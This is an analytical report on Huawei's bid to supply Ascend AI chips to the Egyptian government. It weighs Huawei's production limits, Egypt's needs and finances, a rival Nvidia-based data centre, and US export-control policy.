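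That problem helps to explain the 950's modest speed, which Huawei seems to have accepted so that it could make more chips. Each 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and a teardown found that TSMC had made them. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI estimates that this would roughly double the yield, from 18% to 35%.

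Better machines would ease the trade-off, but export controls stop SMIC from getting them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area until at least 2030.

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter limit. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Huawei used much of that stock in 2025. Epoch AI expects the rest to run out during 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, above all CXMT, which has only begun to make it in quantity. The shortage affects the 950DT but not the 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already produce in bulk.

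Estimates of total output for 2025 vary widely. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips for all of China and a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 Ascends, most of them 910Cs, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower figure for finished chips that McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also estimated about 800,000. The higher figures look more convincing because they account for the foreign parts Huawei had stockpiled, but nobody outside the company has a reliable count.

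For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million:

- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs, built with stockpiled and smuggled memory
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but the split between chip models matters more for Egypt than the total. On these figures, 2,008 chips are about 0.1% of all the Ascends Huawei will make this year and 0.6% of the 950DTs, the better chip, so Huawei could fill the order with a few days' output of 950DTs.

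Timing was a greater obstacle when Huawei made the bid. It had planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026, so in August it was offering a chip it had barely started to ship. DeepSeek's use of 950DTs by 1 December suggests production has kept to schedule. A year earlier, Huawei had so few 910Cs that it offered foreign buyers an older model.

### Who else wants the chips

DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's output this year. DeepSeek does not need them all at once, though, because the site will begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data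 centre*.

Other Chinese customers have bought on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in the region, which ByteDance may own and use, holds around 160,000 910Cs, equivalent to 123,000 H100s. Huawei also competes with Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba for CXMT's memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

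Huawei also needs chips for its own data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines the company's campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the amount of heat the units could remove to estimate the power available for computers. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which Ascend chips had filled the buildings. They estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

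Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Egypt's order would provide little more than 1% of Horinger's capacity and less than 0.1% of Colossus 2's. Huawei has the experience to run a cluster of that size, but China has strong reasons to keep its chips at home because its biggest sites are so far behind.

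The next building at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000 950-series chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will open in early 2028. Earlier buildings there took about two years from the first work on the shell to full operation, twice as long as Huawei has promised for Egypt's project. But Egypt's project would be far smaller. Epoch AI's projection for the new building implies a little under two kilowatts per chip, so 2,008 chips would need three to four megawatts before cooling. Huawei could plausibly install them in an existing building within a year.

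McGuire argued that China could not spare chips for large data centres abroad, and that remains persuasive. But diverting a couple of thousand chips would hardly delay DeepSeek, and they could be worth more to Huawei in Egypt than at home, because they would give it a first foreign customer to show to others. Repeating the sale in ten countries would take only about 20,000 chips. The shortage would seriously constrain Huawei if those customers then ordered clusters the size of those in Inner Mongolia.

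### Is Huawei closing the gap with Nvidia?

In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Huawei would fall further behind. He calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He also found that Huawei could not compensate by making more chips. Even on assumptions he considered very generous, its output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

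Epoch AI reached similar results in 2026. It estimates that Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's today and will be 17.5 times as fast next year, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia this year. Both forecasts take their chip speeds from the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is now 800,000 chips, the figure McGuire used as his "generous" assumption. His main estimate therefore seems too low, but his conclusion still holds because Nvidia makes more chips and they are much faster.

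The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Epoch AI earlier found that the specifications of Chinese hardware were catching up, with the 910C about three times slower than Nvidia's B200. Since then, Nvidia has put much of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, where the 950 does worst. The 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth.

Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China may not need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can link enough weaker chips into an effective system. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips. Xu said it would deliver 6.7 times the computing power of an upcoming Nvidia system, though by his figures it would use almost 57 times as many processors.

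Linking chips also becomes less efficient as the system grows. Within one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed. According to Epoch AI, messages between distant chips in the SuperPoD pass through shared connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this matters. The approach may suit Egypt better than it would suit a frontier developer, since 22 cabinets would have fewer long connections than the full 128.

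The sharpest disagreement is over software. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek's December figures support Shan and Patel on inference, at least for a customer with some of the best engineers in China. The figures are weaker evidence that a ministry in Cairo could get similar results without much help from Huawei.

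Huawei has brought its plans forward since McGuire wrote. He expected it to have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei now intends to release the first of its next-generation chips, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that the 960PR will have twice the 4-bit speed Huawei had led people to expect. That would be about 8 petaflops, nearly a quarter of Rubin's speed, so the gap at 4 bits could be well below seventeen times by the end of 2027.

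Releasing chips earlier does not give Huawei more memory or better factories. A week after Huawei's announcement, Somala and Bye (2026) still estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company's total output of computing power was roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported one executive's claim that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, but Xu himself expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". McGuire and Epoch AI have a much stronger case on total computing power.

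If Egypt signed a contract now, Huawei's twelve-month plan would finish at the end of 2027. Under the faster schedule, the 960DT should have been on sale for most of a year by then. That chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 times the 950's memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Egypt would have good reason to ask for the newer model or a lower price.

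## What does Egypt need, and what has it chosen so far?

By 5 December 2026 there was no public report that Egypt had awarded the government tender to Huawei or anyone else. In September, three companies agreed to build a $1 billion commercial data centre in Egypt that would use Nvidia chips. That project is separate from the tender, with private owners and mostly different customers, and it does not settle what the Egyptian state will buy for itself. Some coverage nonetheless treated the deal as an American win over Huawei.

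### What the government wants from AI

Egypt's official plan is the second edition of the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the National Council for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI), a government body. It covers 2025 to 2030 and makes infrastructure one of its six pillars. A summary in the OECD's policy database, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists targets of 30,000 AI experts and more than 250 start-ups by 2030. Egypt also wants a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular jobs.

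The best-known target is 7.7% of GDP, but sources disagree about what it measures. The OECD summary applies it to the whole information and communications sector, while Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* applies it to AI alone. Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* gives the goal as more than $42.7 billion from AI. Both numbers match the consultancy PwC's 2018 forecast of AI's contribution to Egypt's economy, so the target probably began as an estimate for AI. That forecast is now eight years old, which makes it a weak guide to how many chips Egypt needs.

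Of Egypt's published goals, the foundation model has the clearest need for AI chips. The country's main effort so far is Karnak, an Arabic language model developed under the communications ministry. Huawei's training cluster could finish a sizeable run to improve a model like this in about a day, so one national model would hardly need the cluster all year, even with many repeat runs.

The strategy's other priorities include health, agriculture and justice, where most of the work would be inference. Public accounts of Huawei's bid focus on surveillance and military uses, so the tender seems to overlap only partly with Egypt's stated aims.

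### Dollars and debt

Egypt is short of foreign currency. Its external debt exceeds $165 billion and its current International Monetary Fund loan programme ends in December 2026, according to theCUBE Research. The Suez Canal, one of the country's main sources of dollars, has lost more than 60% of its revenue because of the war in Gaza and the conflict between the United States and Iran, according to *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit* (Hamzawy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

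Egypt's debt does not by itself rule out Huawei's offer. The chips would cost roughly $40 million, and even with servers, networking and buildings added, the total would be tiny compared with what Egypt already owes. The currency of the contract and the terms of any loan probably matter more than the price.

China can help Egypt use fewer dollars. theCUBE Research reports that Egypt and China have doubled their currency swap, an arrangement in which two central banks lend each other their own money. Egypt can use the yuan to pay Chinese suppliers and keep its dollars for other imports, though it must eventually repay the yuan. During Xi's visit, the two governments also promised to do more of their trade in local currencies. Nobody has shown that either arrangement covers Huawei's bid.

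Egypt has looked to private investors for most of its other data centres. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with an arm of the Egyptian construction group Hassan Allam, according to the Egyptian Gazette's *$400m data centre project to boost Egypt’s digital ambitions* (2026). Telecompaper's *Egypt signs USD 400 mln data centre deal with Hassan Allam* reports that the telecoms regulator granted the licence and that the company will invest about $400 million in the first phase. The AI strategy also proposes a fund of $430 million to $860 million, but Business Monthly's *Powering Egypt’s AI Future* (2025) says the money would support AI companies and encourage firms to use AI, so it might not pay for government chips.

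This reliance on outside capital is typical of Egypt's economic policy. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes the country's development model as built on megaprojects and increasingly dependent on outside finance. A supplier that brings its own funding therefore starts with an advantage in Egypt, regardless of how well its chips perform.

### Electricity and cables

Data centres would add little to Egypt's peak electricity demand, which is roughly 40 gigawatts, although Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, considers electricity the main risk to them, pointing to years of energy deficits. A 20-megawatt data centre would add about 0.05% to peak demand. Huawei's 2,008 chips would add much less, since they would draw three to four megawatts before cooling. Even 200 megawatts would add only 0.5%.

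Fuel and grid connections are more likely to cause trouble than the national electricity total. Egypt generates most of its electricity from natural gas, and a drone, probably Iranian, struck one of its gas facilities in July 2026, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. A large data centre also needs its own substation and cables, which can take longer to build than the computer halls. Owners of AI chips lose money quickly when the chips sit unpowered, because newer models soon make them less valuable.

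Egypt's location is a stronger selling point. Many of the submarine cables between Europe and Asia cross the country between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean, and the government has allocated more than $600 million to develop its cable network, according to the SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry body. A data centre near those cables can answer requests from several countries with little delay. This is a good reason for a private company to rent out computing from Egypt, but it matters much less for a government cluster whose users are nearly all in Egypt.

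### Huawei's head start in the cloud

None of the three largest American cloud companies has a major presence in Egypt. Middle East AI News' *Egypt to draft national data centre strategy*, which draws on the communications ministry, describes this as a real obstacle because Egyptian organisations cannot move their data and software abroad. They have to build their own AI tools or pay for private installations that soon become outdated. Egypt's data protection law does allow some transfers abroad under licence, so "cannot" is a little strong, but the rules clearly favour suppliers with machines inside the country.

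Huawei has such machines in Cairo, where it has run a cloud region, a set of data centres serving one area, since 2024. It can therefore sell local cloud services in Egypt, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot yet do. According to Arab Finance, government officials attended Huawei's summit in Egypt in April 2026, where the company released its reference design for AI data centres. The summit gave Huawei an early chance to show officials what it thought a government data centre should contain, though there is no evidence that the company shaped the tender it answered four months later.

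Hosting the machines in Egypt does not guarantee that Egypt controls them. theCUBE Research argues that Egypt would have operational control only if Egyptian staff had full administrative access, an Egyptian body held the encryption keys, and Egypt's own security systems logged everything the vendor did. It found that neither the Chinese nor the American side was offering this. Egypt could demand these conditions from either supplier, and they would probably protect it more than its choice of chip would.

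The supplier's home government is a further concern. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad. Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work. The risk of US access would be greater in a cloud run by Microsoft than in one run by an African company using Nvidia chips.

Egypt's data protection law would cover an ordinary commercial data centre, but Article 3 exempts national security bodies, so the law would not cover the most sensitive uses in Huawei's bid.

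### Military ties with the United States

The United States has supported Egypt's military for much longer than Huawei has provided cloud services there. It has provided $1.3 billion a year in military finance since the Camp David Accords of 1978, which led to peace between Egypt and Israel. Egypt uses this money mainly to buy American weapons and services, so it cannot spend it on AI chips.

*From Aid to Mutual Advantage*, a Princeton University policy report by Tarafdar, Yost and colleagues, concludes that American aid to Egypt is "not an instrument of leverage" and describes it largely as what Washington pays for a stable strategic relationship. The argument is persuasive here because Washington gets military access and diplomatic coordination in return, and would put both at risk if it used the aid to block Huawei from a contract for a couple of thousand chips. There is no public evidence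 that American officials have linked the aid to the tender.

Egypt has also begun to widen its military relations. A few days before Xi arrived, Chinese fighter jets and Egypt's Western-made ones simulated combat in the two air forces' second joint exercise, according to Hamzawy. The Washington Institute argues that China has generally been more willing than the United States to offer Egypt investment, construction and advanced technology, as well as weapons with fewer restrictions on their use. Huawei's data centres would serve the Egyptian military, so they would add to its ties with China, the part of the relationship that worries Washington most.

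### The Nvidia-based data centre

On 8 September 2026, six days after Xi's talks with Sisi, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric agreed to establish Africa Data Centres Egypt. Vodafone Business, part of the British telecoms group, will bring in cloud services and business customers. Cassava, a pan-African company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, will operate the data centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia. Elsewedy, an Egyptian engineering firm, will handle construction and power.

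The companies plan 20 megawatts of capacity in the first three years and 200 megawatts eventually, according to Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. Vodafone and Cassava signed a separate agreement the same day for the AI part of the site, which will rent out computing time on Nvidia GPUs. The AI part may therefore have to share the 20 megawatts with ordinary servers.

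The full investment is uncertain. Egypt's communications ministry expects $200 million of foreign investment at first and $1 billion on completion. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment* calls the larger figure a maximum, and TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* describes the joint venture as "potential". The companies have not published their contracts, so it is unclear whether any of them must invest if customers do not appear. At most, the companies seem committed to the joint venture and its first phase, with the other 180 megawatts depending on demand, power and new funding.

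The ministry witnessed the signing, but there is no sign that it agreed to pay for the centre or rent capacity there. If foreign partners do provide the $200 million, the arrangement suits Egypt's finances well because it would bring in dollars, whereas the government tender would use up foreign currency. The centre will still have to buy foreign chips, and if Egyptian customers pay in pounds, someone has to bear the risk that the pound falls.

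| | Government tender | Africa Data Centres Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Egyptian state | Businesses, and possibly public bodies, that rent capacity |
| Main uses | Military, surveillance and other public services | Cloud hosting and GPU rental |
| Chips | 2,008 Ascends in Huawei's bid | Nvidia chips, number undisclosed |
| Who pays | The state, on undisclosed terms | Private partners, with foreign investment |
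| Timetable | Twelve months in Huawei's bid | 20 megawatts in the first three years |
| Latest status | No award reported by 5 December | No construction milestones or customers reported by 7 November |

Delays are quite likely. Williams notes that Cassava promised Nvidia computing in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026. Huawei's twelve-month promise is untested.

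### How many chips could 20 megawatts support?

Nvidia's B300 uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server and network around it. If all 20 megawatts went to such chips:

- 20,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts ≈ 10,000 B300s

This is an upper limit. If the 20 megawatts also has to cover cooling and other losses, and these take a quarter of it, the number falls to about 7,500. Running ordinary cloud servers on the same power would reduce it further.

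Even so, the limit is far above Huawei's offer. Ten thousand chips is about five times Huawei's 2,008, but a full 20-megawatt site could do 25 to 33 times as much arithmetic, because all of Huawei's chips together would match only 300 to 400 B300s. The partners could match the arithmetic in Huawei's bid with about 4% of their first-phase power, or its memory bandwidth with about 10%.

They will probably run out of money well before they run out of power. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, 10,000 B300s would cost $400 million, twice the planned investment in the first phase. Filling 200 megawatts would take 100,000 chips and $4 billion, four times the announced total. Developers also commonly expect to spend around $10 million per megawatt on the building, power equipment and cooling, which would use up the first $200 million and leave nothing for chips.

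The announced sums therefore look more like the cost of a data centre alone than of one full of top Nvidia processors. Cassava might pay for the GPUs separately, under its own deal with Nvidia, or customers might bring their own equipment. If the partners spent half of the first $200 million on B300s, they could buy 2,500. Those would provide six to eight times the raw computing power offered in Huawei's bid, but a few hundred chips would be a more cautious start for a business with no announced customers.

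### Did the deal "go to Washington"?

Lee used that phrase in the headline of an article for Alhurra, which presents the Nvidia-based centre as evidence that China's technology business in the region is broader than it is deep. The phrase is a fair description of the chips. An Egyptian company that rents GPUs from the centre will use American processors and probably Nvidia's CUDA software, and Nvidia will gain a customer in a country it had largely neglected.

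There is no evidence that Huawei competed for the Vodafone project, a private venture that the companies could build without winning the government's tender. On the day the companies signed, Thompson (2026) reported that Egypt had not yet announced a decision on Huawei's bid.

The project also began well before Washington's search for a rival offer. In March 2025, 17 months before Huawei's bid became public, Cassava agreed with Nvidia to install GPUs in several African countries, including Egypt, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). The rivalry may have encouraged the partners to sign when they did, or the ministry to publicise the signing, but it cannot explain why Cassava chose Egypt.

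None of the three partners is American, and no public account says that the State Department arranged or financed their agreement. The data centre is easily confused with a US proposal to compete with Huawei because Nvidia appears in accounts of both. *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), an AFP report carried in Estado de Minas, describes the data centre and then says that Washington had responded to Huawei with a competing proposal involving Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, but it does not say that the two are the same project.

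Washington has some control over the outcome. Advanced Nvidia chips need a US export licence to enter Egypt, and there is no public report of a licence for this site. The partners can build and power the centre without one, but they cannot install the chips they have advertised.

The commercial centre could make the government tender unnecessary for some work. A ministry that wants an Arabic chatbot or help with processing documents could rent GPUs there instead of buying them, and the communications minister, Raafat Hindi, has said that the centre will allow secure local data hosting. The centre is less suited to military and police systems, because security agencies may refuse to put a population database in a commercial building, and the operators may refuse to host uses that could endanger their supply of American chips. Both projects could therefore easily go ahead.

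### The Nvidia memorandum and the open tender

Nvidia has also been building direct ties with Egypt. In July 2026, a month before the news of Huawei's bid, more than 120 founders, investors and others attended its first event for start-ups at the Grand Egyptian Museum. In September the company sent two of its regional leaders to a reception in Cairo, according to Wamda's *NVIDIA, RiseUp host Cairo reception for Egypt’s AI ecosystem* (2026).

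By then the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups, Whitehead (2026) reported on 24 September in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*. Three days later, السيد (2026) argued in *"الاتصالات" وNVIDIA.. تعاون يتجاوز التدريب إلى بناء قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, published in the Egyptian daily Youm7, that Hindi's meeting with Nvidia officials was about more than training courses and showed a larger effort to build computing capacity in Egypt.

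There was no public report by 5 December that the two sides had signed. Memorandums of this kind usually record an intention to cooperate and rarely oblige a government to buy chips or a company to supply them, so a signature alone would be weak evidence of an American advance. A memorandum that named a quantity, a site and a source of money would be much stronger evidence.

Just before Xi's visit, Alhurra reported that Egypt was still considering Huawei's proposal. Since then, there has been no announcement of a winner, a cancellation or a new deadline for the tender. Officials could be waiting for an American offer or bargaining with Huawei over price. They might also have shelved the plan or signed a contract in secret. Secrecy would not be very surprising for a system with military users. Huawei would have a commercial reason to publicise its first known export of Ascend chips, but Egypt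 might insist on confidentiality.

### Why Cairo has kept both sides waiting

"Egypt is hedging, like everyone else in the region," Ahmed Aboudouh, a researcher at the British think tank Chatham House, told L'Orient Today (*Sissi walks a diplomatic tightrope as he welcomes Xi in Cairo*). Hedging here means keeping useful relations with both the US and China so that neither can dictate terms. Hamzawy and Selfe (2026) argue in *In the Middle East and North Africa, America and China Converge More* that the region's governments see the rivalry as an opportunity more than a threat. The Belfer Center describes Egyptian diplomacy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment".

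Egypt was the Soviet Union's main ally in the Middle East in the 1950s and 1960s, and Hamzawy argues that it does not want a similar role with China. He expects Cairo to diversify its partners, including in technology, without giving up its relationship with Washington. Omar (2026) wrote in another September article for Carnegie that Egypt has tried for years to avoid choosing between the United States and China.

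The Washington Institute is less confident that the balance will hold. It expects Egypt to keep accepting Chinese offers unless Washington puts pressure on Cairo or supplies alternatives. The Vodafone project is some evidence against this, because it brings in American technology without any known pressure. But the project does not provide what the government asked for in its tender, and the institute may well be right about the tender. Huawei's is still the only offer whose details are publicly known.

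Hedging explains Egypt's general behaviour better than it predicts this decision, because Egypt could hedge by choosing Huawei for the government and Nvidia for business, by splitting the government order, or by postponing it. Egypt would lose little by postponing for now, since Huawei plans to release a better chip in early 2027 and a rival American offer could improve Egypt's bargaining position even if Cairo never accepted it.

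Using both suppliers would have drawbacks. Egypt has few experienced AI engineers, and some would have to learn Huawei's CANN software while others worked with Nvidia's CUDA. If one system were overloaded, the other could not easily take on its work. Egypt would also need the US government to keep licensing Nvidia chips for the commercial centre while Huawei's engineers worked on systems for the Egyptian military.

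## How does the United States try to keep Huawei's AI chips out of other countries?

The United States cannot forbid Egypt to buy from Huawei, so it tries to change Egypt's incentives. It warns that Huawei's Ascend chips probably break American law, decides which countries may have American chips instead, and helps American companies sell them. Only the warning is aimed directly at Huawei's products. As of 5 December 2026, there was no publicly known penalty for buying or using an Ascend chip, and no publicly known sale under the main programme for promoting American chips.

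### The legal argument against Ascend chips

The warning appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), dated 13 May 2025. General Prohibition 10 works rather like a ban on handling stolen goods, and BIS applied it to Ascend chips in five steps:

1. Huawei's advanced chips fall under US law, because Huawei probably designed them with American software or had them made on equipment derived from American technology.
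2. Huawei therefore needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke the law while making the chips.
4. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, using, financing, transporting or servicing an item if they know of such a violation. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.
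5. BIS has now told the world that a violation is highly probable, so a buyer can hardly plead ignorance.

Anyone who ignores the warning risks fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Huawei announced the 950 series later that year, but BIS called its list illustrative, and its reasoning applies to any Chinese chip above its performance thresholds. The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The 950DT runs at 1 petaflop on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, so the guidance almost certainly covers the training chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*, it does not cover the original Ascend 910, which Huawei bought legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020.

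BIS advised buyers to confirm with their supplier that BIS had authorised the chips' production. Huawei is very unlikely to be able to show that authorisation. BIS also promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis. That would protect a laboratory that took an Ascend chip apart, but probably not a ministry that ran its own models on a few borrowed servers. Even a genuine hardware trial in Egypt would therefore carry some legal risk.

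The US claim of jurisdiction could weaken. Chinese factories still use some American tools and software, but if they replaced all of them with domestic ones, BIS would struggle to show that its rules cover the chips.

BIS had rarely used General Prohibition 10 in this way. Lichtenbaum (2025), a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the rule typically came up when a company admitted to an illegal export and then needed BIS's permission to do anything further with the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of its controls, which put anyone who serviced them on notice. Lichtenbaum sees the same logic in the Ascend guidance.

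The threat is probably weaker for chips than it was for aircraft. An airliner needs fuel and maintenance wherever it lands, often from firms that rely on American parts, while an AI cluster stays in one building and Huawei can supply most of what it needs.

BIS officials have tried to extend the warning to other suppliers. They told industry groups that a firm could be liable for selling a component that someone else installs in a server containing an Ascend chip, or for updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because the component seller arguably never uses or services the chip itself. If BIS is right, an American firm could be liable for a part in one of Huawei's Cairo servers without handling an Ascend chip.

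### "Anywhere in the world"

The Commerce Department first announced the guidance in stronger terms, saying in a press statement that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, The Japan Times reported. Beijing accused the Trump administration of undermining the two countries' recent trade talks in Geneva. The department soon changed the statement to refer to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend chips.

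China's commerce ministry also threatened to retaliate, saying that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. An Egyptian contractor with customers in both countries could therefore face a penalty from Washington for working on Ascend servers, or from Beijing for refusing to.

The change of wording had little effect on the law, since the guidance says only that a violation is likely. Law firms still disagreed about how to read it. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounts to a prohibition, even for people outside the United States, and that the usual license exceptions do not help because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver. Freshfields wrote only that dealings in the chips "may potentially violate"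 the rules. Freshfields's reading is closer to the text, but most corporate lawyers would probably advise clients to follow Crowell & Moring's, since few companies want to be the test case.

### Has anyone been penalised?

Several law firms expected aggressive enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025). More than eighteen months later, BIS is not publicly known to have punished anyone for buying or using an Ascend chip.

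The United States does not seem to be lenient on export violations in general. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising, while the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters. *The U.S. Trade Sanctions Are Harming Everyone Else Except Huawei* (Sohail, 2026) also reports a multimillion-dollar fine against a foreign company for supplying parts to Huawei.

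A likelier explanation is that there have been few suitable targets. Nearly all Ascend users are in China, where American investigators have little reach and where Washington may not want another dispute during trade negotiations. A completed sale to Egypt would give BIS its first conspicuous target outside China, but the buyer would be a friendly government whose military cooperation Washington values. A fine on an Egyptian ministry would harm relations with Cairo and might be impossible to enforce.

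The private firms involved in such a sale would be easier to punish, because most of them need dollars or American technology. A bank that financed the chips, a shipping company that carried them or a local contractor that maintained them would violate General Prohibition 10. Huawei could, however, replace many of these firms with Chinese banks, ships and engineers. The guidance could therefore make the deal slower and more expensive, but it probably could not stop a government determined to buy.

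### Licences for American chips

US export licences affect Huawei less directly. A government has more reason to consider Huawei's Ascend chips if it faces a long wait for Nvidia's than if it can buy them easily. Licences also let Washington attach conditions to a sale, such as who may use the machines.

Washington's first AI chip controls, in October 2022, mainly targeted China. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Egypt, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through intermediaries. American suppliers could still sell the chips to Egypt, but they now needed official approval, while Huawei could offer its own chips without it.

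The Biden administration announced a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could have bought American chips with few restrictions.
- **Most other countries, including Egypt.** Each would have had a national cap, normally equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies that met strict security standards could have obtained chips outside the cap.
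- **Countries under a US arms embargo, including China.** These would have remained almost entirely cut off.

The caps were meant to keep most large-scale AI computing in the United States and allied countries, and to give other countries a reason to accept American security standards. Critics feared the caps would push middle-tier countries to buy from Huawei.

However, the rule exempted purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer. The 2,008 Huawei chips Egypt is considering do about as much arithmetic as 1,015 H100s, so an American company could have matched Huawei's bid without the licence that the current rule requires.

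The exemption never helped anyone because the Trump administration abandoned the rule 48 hours before companies had to comply, calling it "burdensome", according to Kharon. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff not to enforce it and that the department promised a replacement. BIS announced the decision on 13 May 2025, the same day as the Ascend guidance. Together, the two moves would make American chips easier to buy and Chinese chips riskier.

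The legal position then remained unsettled for eighteen months. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left it in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which of its provisions still applied. BIS formally repealed most of it only on 19 November 2026. In the repealing rule, BIS also restored the older licence requirement for countries such as Egypt and removed several of the Diffusion Rule's exemptions.

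### Bargaining country by country

Washington has largely replaced the caps with separate negotiations. The fullest recent example is the deal described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. QAI, the national AI company, may receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar.

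If the chips are at least as powerful as H100s, QAI's share alone is twice what the Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed the whole country. In return, Qatar accepted rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The figures are upper limits rather than orders, and the announcement does not mention Huawei.

Bargaining lets officials fit the terms to each country, but they can negotiate with only a limited number of countries at once. Qatar had promised an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, and the Commerce Department expects the chip sales to bring in tens of billions of dollars. Egypt could match the raw computing power in Huawei's bid with about $16 million of Nvidia chips. A case-by-case system naturally puts rich buyers first, and there is no public sign that Washington and Cairo have negotiated a similar agreement.

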